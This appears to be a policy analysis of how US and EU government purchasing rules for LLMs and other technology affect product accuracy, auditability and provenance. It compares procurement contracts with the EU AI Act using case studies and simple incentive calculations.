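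In 2012 the French government told agencies to favour open-source software. Nagle (2019), in *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness*, used the rest of the EU as a comparison group and estimated that the policy led to nearly 600,000 more open-source contributions a year from France. Because only one country changed its policy, the estimate could include the effects of anything else that affected French programmers at about the same time. The number of contributions also doesn't measure their quality.

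The spillover was largely automatic in this case, because a fix to open-source code is available to everyone as soon as its author publishes it. The developer of a closed LLM, by contrast, has to decide whether to give its other customers an improvement it made for the government.

### Facial recognition in China

The best study of a spillover in AI is *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), which looked at Chinese facial-recognition companies that won contracts from police and other public security agencies. These contracts often gave the company access to video from street cameras, which it could use to train its algorithms. It could then sell software built on the same algorithms to other buyers, such as a shop that wanted to track customers.

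The researchers compared companies that had won a first contract from a public security agency. For 387 of them, the agency was in an area with many surveillance cameras per person, and for 532 it was in an area with few. Over the next three years, the companies with access to more video released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20% on what they had produced before the contract. They also released about 2.9 more products for government.

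The main doubt is that agencies with many cameras may have chosen companies that were about to grow anyway. Those companies were older, better funded and already produced more software. But the two groups of companies had followed similar trends before their contracts, and controlling for age, funding and earlier output barely changed the result, so I doubt selection explains all of it.

The study shows that government contracts can direct what AI companies build, but it doesn't show that the contracts make the products more reliable. Beraja and colleagues counted software releases regardless of accuracy, so camera software that misidentified one shop customer in ten would have counted as much as software that never made a mistake. The spillover also came from the data the contracts supplied, not from any standard the companies had to meet.

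US rules mostly prevent developers from directly using an agency's records of wrong answers to improve the models they sell to other customers. OMB memo M-25-22 tells agencies to stop suppliers from training commercial AI on non-public government data unless the agency consents. There are good privacy reasons for this, since few benefit claimants would want their letters in a chatbot's training data.

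### Artificial limbs in two wars

A supplier under pressure from a buyer improves whatever the contract rewards, which may not be what the buyer wanted. Clemens and Rogers (2023), in *Demand Shocks, Procurement Policies, and the Nature of Medical Innovation*, studied this using patents for artificial limbs from the American Civil War and the First World War. They read about 1,200 patents closely, recorded what each emphasised, and trained a model to do the same for the rest. Their comparison group was patents for other medical and mechanical inventions.

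Both wars caused a surge in patents for artificial limbs, to about 2.6 times the level expected from the comparison group, but inventors worked on different problems in each war.

| | Civil War | First World War |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Fixed at $75 a leg and $50 an arm | Terms for limbs unknown; war contracts commonly covered costs plus a margin |
| Who chose the limb | The veteran, from an approved list | Mainly the military medical service |
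| Cheaper and simpler production | Emphasis more than doubled | Little change |
| Comfort | More emphasis | Less emphasis |
| Attachments for work, such as hammers | No clear shift | More emphasis |

One leading manufacturer had told the government that an artificial leg cost $150 to make, so at a price of $75 it had to cut costs or lose money. Veterans cared about comfort, and inventors worked on it while veterans were choosing the legs. Medical officials in the later war wanted the men back at work.

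The two wars were half a century apart and differed in many ways besides their contracts, and Clemens and Rogers acknowledge that they can't separate all the causes. Their best evidence that price mattered comes from comparing artificial arms and legs during the Civil War. The government's payment covered a smaller share of the cost of an arm than of a leg, and patents for arms shifted further towards cutting costs.

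A board of physicians had to judge an artificial limb "serviceable" before Union veterans could choose it. That test kept out the worst limbs but evidently didn't produce good ones, because most veterans took cash when the government later offered it as an alternative to a replacement limb. A contract for an LLM assistant with a fixed price and a single acceptance test creates similar incentives. Once the assistant has passed, the supplier earns more by spending less on each answer, for example by switching to a smaller model.

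Low prices can also reduce quality directly. *The Long-Run Impacts of Regulated Price Cuts* (Ji and Rogers, 2024) studied medical devices for which Medicare, the US health programme for older people, cut its prices by 61% over ten years. New product introductions fell by 25% and patent filings by 75%. Manufacturers also outsourced more production abroad, which was associated with higher defect rates. Government discounts are unlikely to have such a large effect on general-purpose LLMs, because developers earn most of their revenue elsewhere. Discounts could matter more for a small company that makes a specialist product for benefits agencies.

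### Accessible technology under Section 508

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires US federal agencies to buy and use technology that is accessible to people with disabilities. It has applied to purchases since 2001, long enough to show what can happen to a purchasing standard after the initial enthusiasm fades.

The latest government-wide figures come from GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, which covers 60 agencies and many of their component organisations. Agencies averaged 1.96 out of 5 for the accessibility of their technology. Only 37% of their most viewed public web pages, 37% of their most viewed public documents and 45% of videos fully met the standard. The U.S. Access Board wrote in *General Services Administration Publishes Annual Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment* (2026) that the government "continues to fall short of its legal and statutory obligations".

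The web page figure was 23% a year earlier, according to Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA’s latest Section 508 assessment*. GSA warns against comparing the two years, despite the apparent progress, because fewer agencies responded and fewer reported lacking the resources to test.

The assessment also found that 48% of agencies almost always put accessibility requirements in their solicitations, but only 30% almost always checked that the delivered product met them, and about a quarter rarely or never did. Agencies had tested about 5% of their software in the past year, and 47% of what they tested fully conformed. How well an agency handled accessibility in its purchasing had no meaningful correlation with how accessible its tested technology was. Putting accessibility requirements in contracts seems to have achieved little where nobody checked whether the products met them.

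Many agencies rely on conformance reports, in which a supplier describes how fully its product meets each part of the standard. Agencies told GSA that these reports remain inconsistent or unreliable, so their own staff have to retest the products. This is a discouraging precedent for the GSA clause, which lets contractors show compliance partly through attestations.

Suppliers aren't responsible for all of this. Agency staff often write their agencies' web pages, where the most common faults include images without text descriptions and text that is too faint. There is also no comparison group, so federal technology might have been even less accessible without the rule. Some improvements have presumably reached private customers, because large companies sell much the same office software to everyone. But private websites have not caught up. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State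 University, found detectable faults on about 95% of a million popular home pages in 2025.

### The secure-software attestation

In September 2022, OMB told agencies to get signed statements from software producers that they followed certain secure development practices. The White House approved a standard form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden Era Software Security Requirements*. OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026.

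Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) reports that the director, Russell Vought, complained of "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Each agency can now decide whether to use the form and whether to ask for a list of a product's software components. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts that this will leave suppliers with more uncertainty. The administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into the federal purchasing regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

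There is no good estimate of whether the attestation made software more secure. Lipner, who runs the software industry group SAFECode, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group didn't find the form especially burdensome, because any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already. This is a reason to doubt that the attestation changed much at the best companies. The form could still have pushed weaker companies to improve, but they had to provide only a signature, not a test result.

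The repeal also matters for LLM rules because a developer that expects a requirement to disappear has little reason to spend two years changing its product to meet it. Vought's own memo on LLMs, M-26-04, lapses in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. Meeting LEED and Energy Star standards was a safer investment because builders and manufacturers could use the labels to attract private customers even if the government repealed its purchasing rules.

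### When improvements spread

Three conditions help explain these results: the buyer has a cheap pass-or-fail test, the supplier sells one product to all its customers, and private buyers want the same feature.

| Purchase | Test | What customers share | Private demand | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green buildings | Certificate from an outside body | Architects and contractors | Higher rents | Probably |
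| Energy Star | Power meter | The whole computer | Lower electricity bills | Plausible, but nobody isolated it |
| French open-source rule | The software's licence | The code | Free software | Probably |
| Chinese facial recognition | None for reliability | Data and algorithms | Shops and other businesses | More software, of unknown quality |
| Section 508 | Part software check, part human judgment | Office software, but not agencies' own pages | Apparently weak | Unclear |
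| Software attestation | The supplier's signature | Development practices | Strong for security, less so for the form | No good evidence |

The second condition is slightly too strict, because LEED spread even though every building is different. Private developers and cities shared a group of architects who had learned the standard. For LLMs, the equivalent would be engineers who know how to build an acceptance test, or a company whose business is grading answers. An agency that pays for the first good test of a benefits assistant may make the next test cheaper for an insurer.

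A pass-or-fail test has drawbacks too. Simcoe and Toffel note that suppliers may cluster just above a sharp threshold, including some that would otherwise have done better. Under a 3% ceiling, a supplier with a 2.9% error rate gains nothing by reducing it to 1%. An agency can address this by giving bidders extra points for lower error rates. A test with predictable contents is also easy to rig, and the government alleged that eClinicalWorks had rigged one.

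### Accuracy, auditability and provenance

Accuracy only partly meets these conditions. Testing is expensive because a benefits agency needs experts to grade about 1,000 answers. Private buyers also want accurate answers, but they ask different questions. Much of the improvement may also benefit only the agency. If its assistant gets better because someone rewrote the instructions or tidied up the benefit rules it searches, a bank using the same model gains nothing.

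The ability to admit uncertainty is more likely to spread, because developers train it partly into the model itself, and hospitals and law firms would value it as much as government agencies would. Some consumers may be annoyed by a chatbot that often declines to answer, but OpenAI evidently accepted that risk when it released a small model that abstained on 52% of the questions in one test.

Auditability fits the conditions best, at least for simple features. An agency can check in minutes whether a log records the model version, the developer can add the field for every customer at once, and banks need such records for their own auditors. But leading developers may already offer what the government asks for, and a requirement they already meet can only improve other suppliers, as with the software attestation. For example, Anthropic gave all developers two months' notice that it was retiring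 a Claude model, while the GSA clause calls for 30 days' access to a successor.

Provenance covers several requirements, and private demand for them varies. Lawyers and researchers want answers with links, and it is easy to check that the links are there. Checking that the linked page supports the sentence takes a person, much as software can detect that an image has a description but not reliably whether the description is right. If contracts test only for the presence of links, then links are likely to spread without assurance that they support the text. Private demand for marks on AI-made text is weaker, because a student or marketing firm may not want others to know that AI wrote it. Few private customers ask where the training data came from.

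### Separate government versions

A developer can also meet the government's requirements in a version that only the government gets. The agency would still benefit, but the improvements wouldn't reach other customers.

Developers already sell such versions, though they differ in how separate they are. In January 2025 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov, which let agencies run its ordinary models in their own Microsoft cloud. That changes where the models run more than how they answer. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. It said these models refused less often when handling classified material and better understood intelligence and defence documents. The better understanding is a reliability improvement that Anthropic made for government customers and advertised as specific to them. In July 2025 xAI launched Grok for Government, which included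 custom models for national security.

The incentive condition from earlier helps predict when a developer will split its product. In that condition, V is the profit at stake, q the chance of a penalty, S the effect on other customers and C the cost of complying. Suppose a separate version costs an extra F to build and maintain. Using it avoids any effect on other customers, so compliance then pays when:

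qV − F > C

In the earlier example of a change that other customers dislike, V is $50 million, q is 0.3, S is −$8 million and C is $10 million. The developer refuses to make the change for everyone, because that would be worth only $7 million, which is less than C. If it can build a separate version for the government for $3 million, complying is worth $12 million, which is more than C. The developer then complies, but only the government gets the change.

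If other customers would welcome the change, so that S is $6 million, a separate version makes no sense, because the developer would spend $3 million to withhold an improvement those customers would pay for. Other customers would probably welcome most accuracy improvements, while a ban on certain political opinions is more likely to end up in a government-only system prompt.

Government and commercial products can still be separated for reasons unrelated to reliability. Agencies often need a secure cloud that has passed its own review, and new models can take longer to reach it. Improvements then pass mainly from the commercial product to the government one. For example, GOV.UK Chat became more accurate partly because of newer models that were not built for the British government.

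An agency that wants the public to benefit could require the developer to make the same change in its commercial model. Such a requirement might be acceptable for accuracy, but a US court would be more sceptical of any condition that applied to more than the product the government was buying. A safer option is to run the same test on both versions and publish the scores. If the government's version got 2% of questions wrong and the public one 6%, private customers would know that a more accurate version existed and could ask for it.

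## Purchasing rules compared with direct regulation

A developer that improves its product for a government customer can withhold the improvement from other customers, whereas a law can require it in every version sold. The EU has tried to make AI reliable mostly through the AI Act, and the US federal government mostly through contracts, so the two approaches can now be compared in practice.

| Criterion | US purchasing rules | EU AI Act |
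|---|---|---|
| Coverage | LLM suppliers to federal agencies, for most uses | Anyone who sells AI in the EU, but the accuracy duty applies only to high-risk uses |
| Speed | About seven months from the first draft of the GSA clause to its start | More than six years from proposal to accuracy duty |
| Precision | A contract can name a task and an error rate, but the GSA clause doesn't | "Appropriate" accuracy, until standards add detail |
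| Penalty | Lost sales and limited removal costs | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Durability | GSA can withdraw the clause; M-26-04 lapses in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise | Only a new law can change it, and the EU passed one in 2026 |
| Democratic control | Public comments, but no vote | Votes by Parliament and Council, but private bodies write the technical standards |

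### Coverage

The AI Act's accuracy duty depends on what a system is used for, not on who buys it. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists sorting CVs, scoring exams and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. No purchasing standard applies to a private employer's CV-sorting software. But the accuracy duty may well not cover the benefits assistant, so the agency needs a contract to set an error rate for it.

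The Act also exempts many older products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarified that a supplier can keep selling a high-risk system without meeting the Act's duties if it lawfully sold at least one unit before those duties start. The exemption ends when the supplier significantly changes the system's design. LLM products may lose it fairly soon because suppliers often replace the underlying models, but someone will have to decide whether a new model counts as a significant change.

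Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes. That is better than the indefinite exemption for systems sold to private buyers, but it is still a long wait, and an agency can put the same requirements in a contract now.

### Speed and the missing standards

GSA published the first draft of its clause in March 2026, and the final text took effect on 19 October. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

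Its preamble blames late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The Parliament voted for the delay on 16 June 2026 and the Council approved it on 29 June. The regulation carries the date 8 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. (The Parliament's research service gives 29 May as the adoption date, which doesn't match the Official Journal.)

Harmonised standards matter because Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. These are European technical standards, and once the Official Journal lists one, suppliers who follow it are presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked in May 2023 for two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline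 and then an extended one in August 2025.

The first of these harmonised standards came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. It covers quality management, meaning how a supplier organises its work, so a supplier could follow it closely and still not know how many wrong answers the law allows.

The amended Act sets fixed dates, so the duties will start in December 2027 even if the other standards are not ready, unless the EU changes the dates again. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argued that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. Raposo's main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. But someone who wants strict rules could share the worry about time, because suppliers may ask for another delay if they still have no standard to follow.

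GSA's speed is less impressive because its clause requires "reasonable efforts" without specifying how accurate an LLM has to be. European standards bodies have spent more than three years on that kind of question. An agency could answer it for one product in a few weeks, but the clause doesn't require any agency to do so.

### Enforcement and fines

The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). They cannot yet penalise inaccuracy in a high-risk system, because Article 15's accuracy requirement does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

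*Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the amended penalties. For most of the Act's duties, a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are €35 million or 7% for banned practices, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. Authorities must also consider how much harm the breach caused, whether it was intentional and how far the company cooperated, so few fines are likely to reach the maximum.

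Regulation 2026/1744 gave the European Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose supplier also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model. The office can demand documents, inspect premises and order a company to give it access to a system. If the company disobeys, the office can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. A contract that allows one audit a year gives a buyer much weaker powers.

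National authorities still supervise some AI systems of particular interest to governments, including those for courts and critical infrastructure. They also supervise most organisations that use AI without developing it, such as benefits agencies.

The Act's penalties are weakest when the offender is a public body. Each member state decides how far authorities can fine its own public bodies, so an agency that fails to keep its logs might face no fine at all. The law firm CMS notes that fines on EU institutions are capped at €750,000 for breaches of most duties. A purchasing standard doesn't fix this, because contract penalties and lost sales fall on the supplier, not on a careless agency.

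### Durability and democratic control

GSA can withdraw its clause without congressional approval, as OMB did with its secure-software attestation requirement. If both timetables hold, OMB memo M-26-04 will expire on 11 December 2027, nine days after the EU's first duties for high-risk AI take effect.

An EU law is harder to undo, because the Parliament and the Council must both agree to change it. But the delay took effect about eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025, which is only slightly longer than it took to write the GSA clause. A law seems to be easiest to weaken just before it takes effect, when companies are complaining about the cost and nobody has yet seen any benefit.

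The AI Act has the better claim to democratic approval because elected politicians voted for it. However, it requires only "appropriate" accuracy and leaves the details to standards bodies, where company experts do much of the drafting. GSA took public comments on its clause but held no vote, and the contract that sets an error rate may never be public. An agency could easily publish its accuracy requirement and keep only the test questions secret.

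A formal US purchasing rule would be a middle course. In October, industry and legal experts urged the FAR Council, which writes the main federal purchasing regulation, to set standards for AI in procurement, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). At the time, federal acquisition rules did not even cover how agencies use AI to evaluate bids. A formal rule takes longer to write than a deviation but is harder to withdraw.

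### Regulation in the United States

US consumer law already covers false claims about accuracy. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said the detector was 53% accurate on general text, and required the company to stop making claims it couldn't support. But a supplier that publishes no accuracy figure is much harder to pursue in this way, even if its product is bad.

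State laws on AI vary widely. California's law on the most powerful models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It covers catastrophic risks, not ordinary wrong answers. In 2024, Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI that was closer to the EU's, but in August 2025 the state delayed its start date from February to June 2026.

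President Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, the same day that OMB issued M-26-04. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, and asked officials to draft federal legislation that would override many of them but not the rules states set for their own purchases and use of AI. If Congress passed such legislation, a state could still keep its purchasing standard even if its other AI law was overridden.

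### Fines and lost sales

The incentive condition for a purchasing standard, qV + S > C, also works for a law. Replace V, the lost profit, with a fine P, and q with r, the chance that an authority imposes it:

rP + S > C

The table applies both conditions to two invented companies that sell high-risk systems in the EU, with S, the effect on other customers, set to zero. One company is a small specialist that sells software for assessing benefit claims. The other is a large developer that sells CV-sorting software, mostly to private employers.

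| | Small specialist | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual turnover | €40 million | €30 billion |
| Profit from public buyers, V | €6 million | €50 million |
| Chance of losing it, q | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Expected loss under the contract, qV | €1.8 million | €15 million |
| Maximum fine, P | €1.2 million | €900 million |
| Chance of the fine, r | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected fine, rP | €0.12 million | €90 million |
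| Cost of complying, C | €1 million | €40 million |
| What makes compliance pay | The contract | The law |

The specialist's maximum fine is low because small companies face the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover. Even if a fine were 80% likely, risking it would cost the specialist less than complying. This limit protects small companies from ruin, but it also makes the law less of a deterrent to the specialists that depend most on public contracts.

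The calculation leaves out an authority's power to order a product off the market. If the specialist made €8 million a year in total, a 12% chance of losing all of it, on top of the expected fine, would make compliance worthwhile. Authorities may well hesitate to issue such an order, because agencies that rely on the product would lose it too.

For the large developer, the result depends on the size of the fine it expects. If the chance of a penalty is 10%, the fine has to exceed €400 million, a little under half the maximum, to outweigh the cost of complying. If the company expects a fine of only €100 million, the chance has to be above 40%. Nobody knows yet which assumption is closer to the truth, because no authority has had an accuracy duty to enforce.

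### The case against regulation by contract

Sanchez-Graells makes the most developed argument against relying on contracts to regulate AI, using the EU model clauses as the main example. The argument goes beyond the complaint about the blank accuracy annex, and each part deserves a separate answer.

Sanchez-Graells argues that the clauses rely on standards that don't exist yet for their content. The record-keeping term, for example, refers to the state of the art and to recognised standards "if available". Sanchez-Graells calls this "regulatory tunnelling", because the contract leaves all the important decisions to standards bodies that cannot be trusted to protect the public.

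Only one harmonised standard had been published by October 2026, so this point is strong for accuracy. It is weaker for auditability, because a buyer can enforce the clauses' terms on test reports, logs and audits without waiting for a standard.

The next claim is that weak buyers become rule-takers, accepting whatever terms the supplier is comfortable with. GAO's findings on the shortage of technical experts in US agencies support this. Sanchez-Graells adds that model clauses can make matters worse by encouraging complacency. A buyer may attach the clauses and assume it has dealt with the risks, and a government may decide it needs no further regulation.

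The argument also holds that buyers police themselves despite a conflict of interest. The EU clauses come in two sets, a demanding one for high-risk AI and a light one for everything else. The light set has no default terms on corrective action, conformity assessment or audit. In 2023, before the AI Act was final, Sanchez-Graells warned that if suppliers could decide whether a use was high-risk, buyers could also game the choice of clauses.

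An agency that wants a product quickly has a reason to call it low-risk. The final Act lets suppliers conclude that certain listed uses are not high-risk, and Regulation 2026/1744 reduced the information they must register when they do. They must still document the assessment, and authorities can ask to see it. The US agencies that reclassified systems around OMB's April 2026 deadline had the same conflict of interest.

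Sanchez-Graells concludes that an independent authority should decide whether public bodies may buy AI and should certify the standards behind each purchase. This would address the conflict of interest, because the authority would gain nothing from a quick purchase. It would also bring scarce experts together in one place.

Requiring an authority's permission for every system would cause delays, because governments make many small AI purchases. Judging by Ontario's figures on chatbot use, staff who can't get an approved tool often use an unapproved one. The authority would also need to decide how accurate a benefits assistant or a court transcription tool has to be, and it would start with the same lack of standards as everyone else. A sensible version would require permission only for systems that affect people's rights and let agencies buy the rest under published terms.

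### Replies to the critique

Buyers could reduce the skills problem by sharing clauses. Sanchez-Graells also wants a library of well-developed options for each annex, so the disagreement is mostly about whether anyone will pay for one. The first agency to write a good accuracy requirement for a benefits assistant bears most of the cost. The next can copy the task description, error categories and pass rule, but it still needs its own test questions.

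Buying together helps with both testing and bargaining power. Suppose an accuracy test costs €50,000, and 20 towns each plan to spend €100,000 a year on the same kind of assistant. A town buying alone is unlikely to spend half that amount on a test. If the towns buy together, the test costs each of them €2,500, and the supplier risks losing €2 million a year in sales. Both q and V in the incentive condition go up.

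Joint purchasing can spread one mistake to many buyers. Supply Ontario, for example, gave accuracy a low weight when it chose AI scribes for its list, so every doctor and hospital that bought from the list faced the same risk of errors. An assistant shared by several towns may also handle some of their local rules badly, so each town should add questions about its own rules to the test.

Buyers can learn from repeated contracts. An agency can use the errors it found in the first year to write better questions for the second, and tighten the limit at renewal if competing products have improved. Legislators can't revise a law as quickly or for one product at a time. But an agency learns only if it records what went wrong, as FEMA failed to do with its damage model. A long relationship can also make the agency more dependent on the supplier and less willing to enforce the terms.

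These replies mostly answer the claim about weak buyers. They address conflicts of interest much less, because a group of 20 towns in a hurry can misclassify a system as easily as a single town can. Outside checks, such as publishing the classification and the reasons for it, would help more. Losing bidders can challenge an award, but they have little reason to monitor how the winning product performs two years later.

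### The EU's procurement reform

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a Public Procurement Act, a single regulation that would replace the EU's three main purchasing directives. The Act could have required public buyers to set a testable accuracy level for AI. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act* doesn't mention AI. The proposal's full title, given in Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)* (2026), names 14 other EU laws it would amend, including the Cyber Resilience Act, on the security of digital products, but not the AI Act.

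Some of the general changes would still affect AI purchases. Quality would normally count for at least 30% of a bid's score. This would stop most buyers from choosing on price alone, but they could still give accuracy very little weight because they would choose which qualities to score. Buyers could also negotiate in every type of procedure. This would help agencies that know what error rate to ask for, but others may end up accepting the supplier's preferred terms.

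A less prominent change in the proposal would help pooled testing the most. The procurement rules would not apply when local and regional authorities share their own resources, so several towns could set up a joint team to test AI products without running a tender for the team's services.

Politis' *EU Proposes Overhaul of Public Procurement Rules* reports that EU officials argue a different part of the reform could provide more support for European firms in sectors including AI and cloud computing. Sanchez-Graells' *Procurement in the EU's AI Continent Action Plan* quotes the EU's 2025 plan for AI, which described public purchasing as a potentially "enormous market for innovative products and services".

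Helping local companies is a legitimate aim, but a preference for European suppliers can weaken a purchasing standard because it may leave fewer bidders who can meet the standard. The EU institutions aim to finish negotiating the final text in the last quarter of 2027, according to Legislative Train's *Public Procurement Act* (2026).

### Using law and contracts together

Laws and contracts can each supply what the other lacks. The AI Act defines which systems are high-risk, requires suppliers to declare their systems' accuracy and provides for fines, but it can't set an error rate for every product. A contract can set that rate for the product being bought, though its penalties are limited. An agency buying software to assess benefit claims could use the Act's definitions, copy the declared accuracy into the contract and add its own limit on serious errors. A supplier that declared a false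 figure could then lose the contract and be fined.

The two penalties add up. Take a company with a turnover of €400 million, which faces a maximum fine of €15 million because that is more than 3% of its turnover. Suppose it has a 10% chance of that fine, a 30% chance of losing €6 million in profit from public buyers, and a compliance cost of €3 million:

0.3 × €6 million + 0.1 × €15 million = €3.3 million

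Neither the contract, at €1.8 million, nor the law, at €1.5 million, would be enough alone. Together they make compliance pay.

Purchasing rules and direct regulation can also make each other easier to enforce. If the contract allows it, an agency could share test results and logs that a regulator would struggle to collect itself. Buyers can require products to be registered with a regulator, as England's health service does for AI scribes.

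Contracts are a risky substitute for law when the buyer wants fewer restrictions. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept an "any lawful use" term, which would have left the law as the only outside limit on how the department used Claude. A contract with that term doesn't restrict uses that legislators have failed to address.
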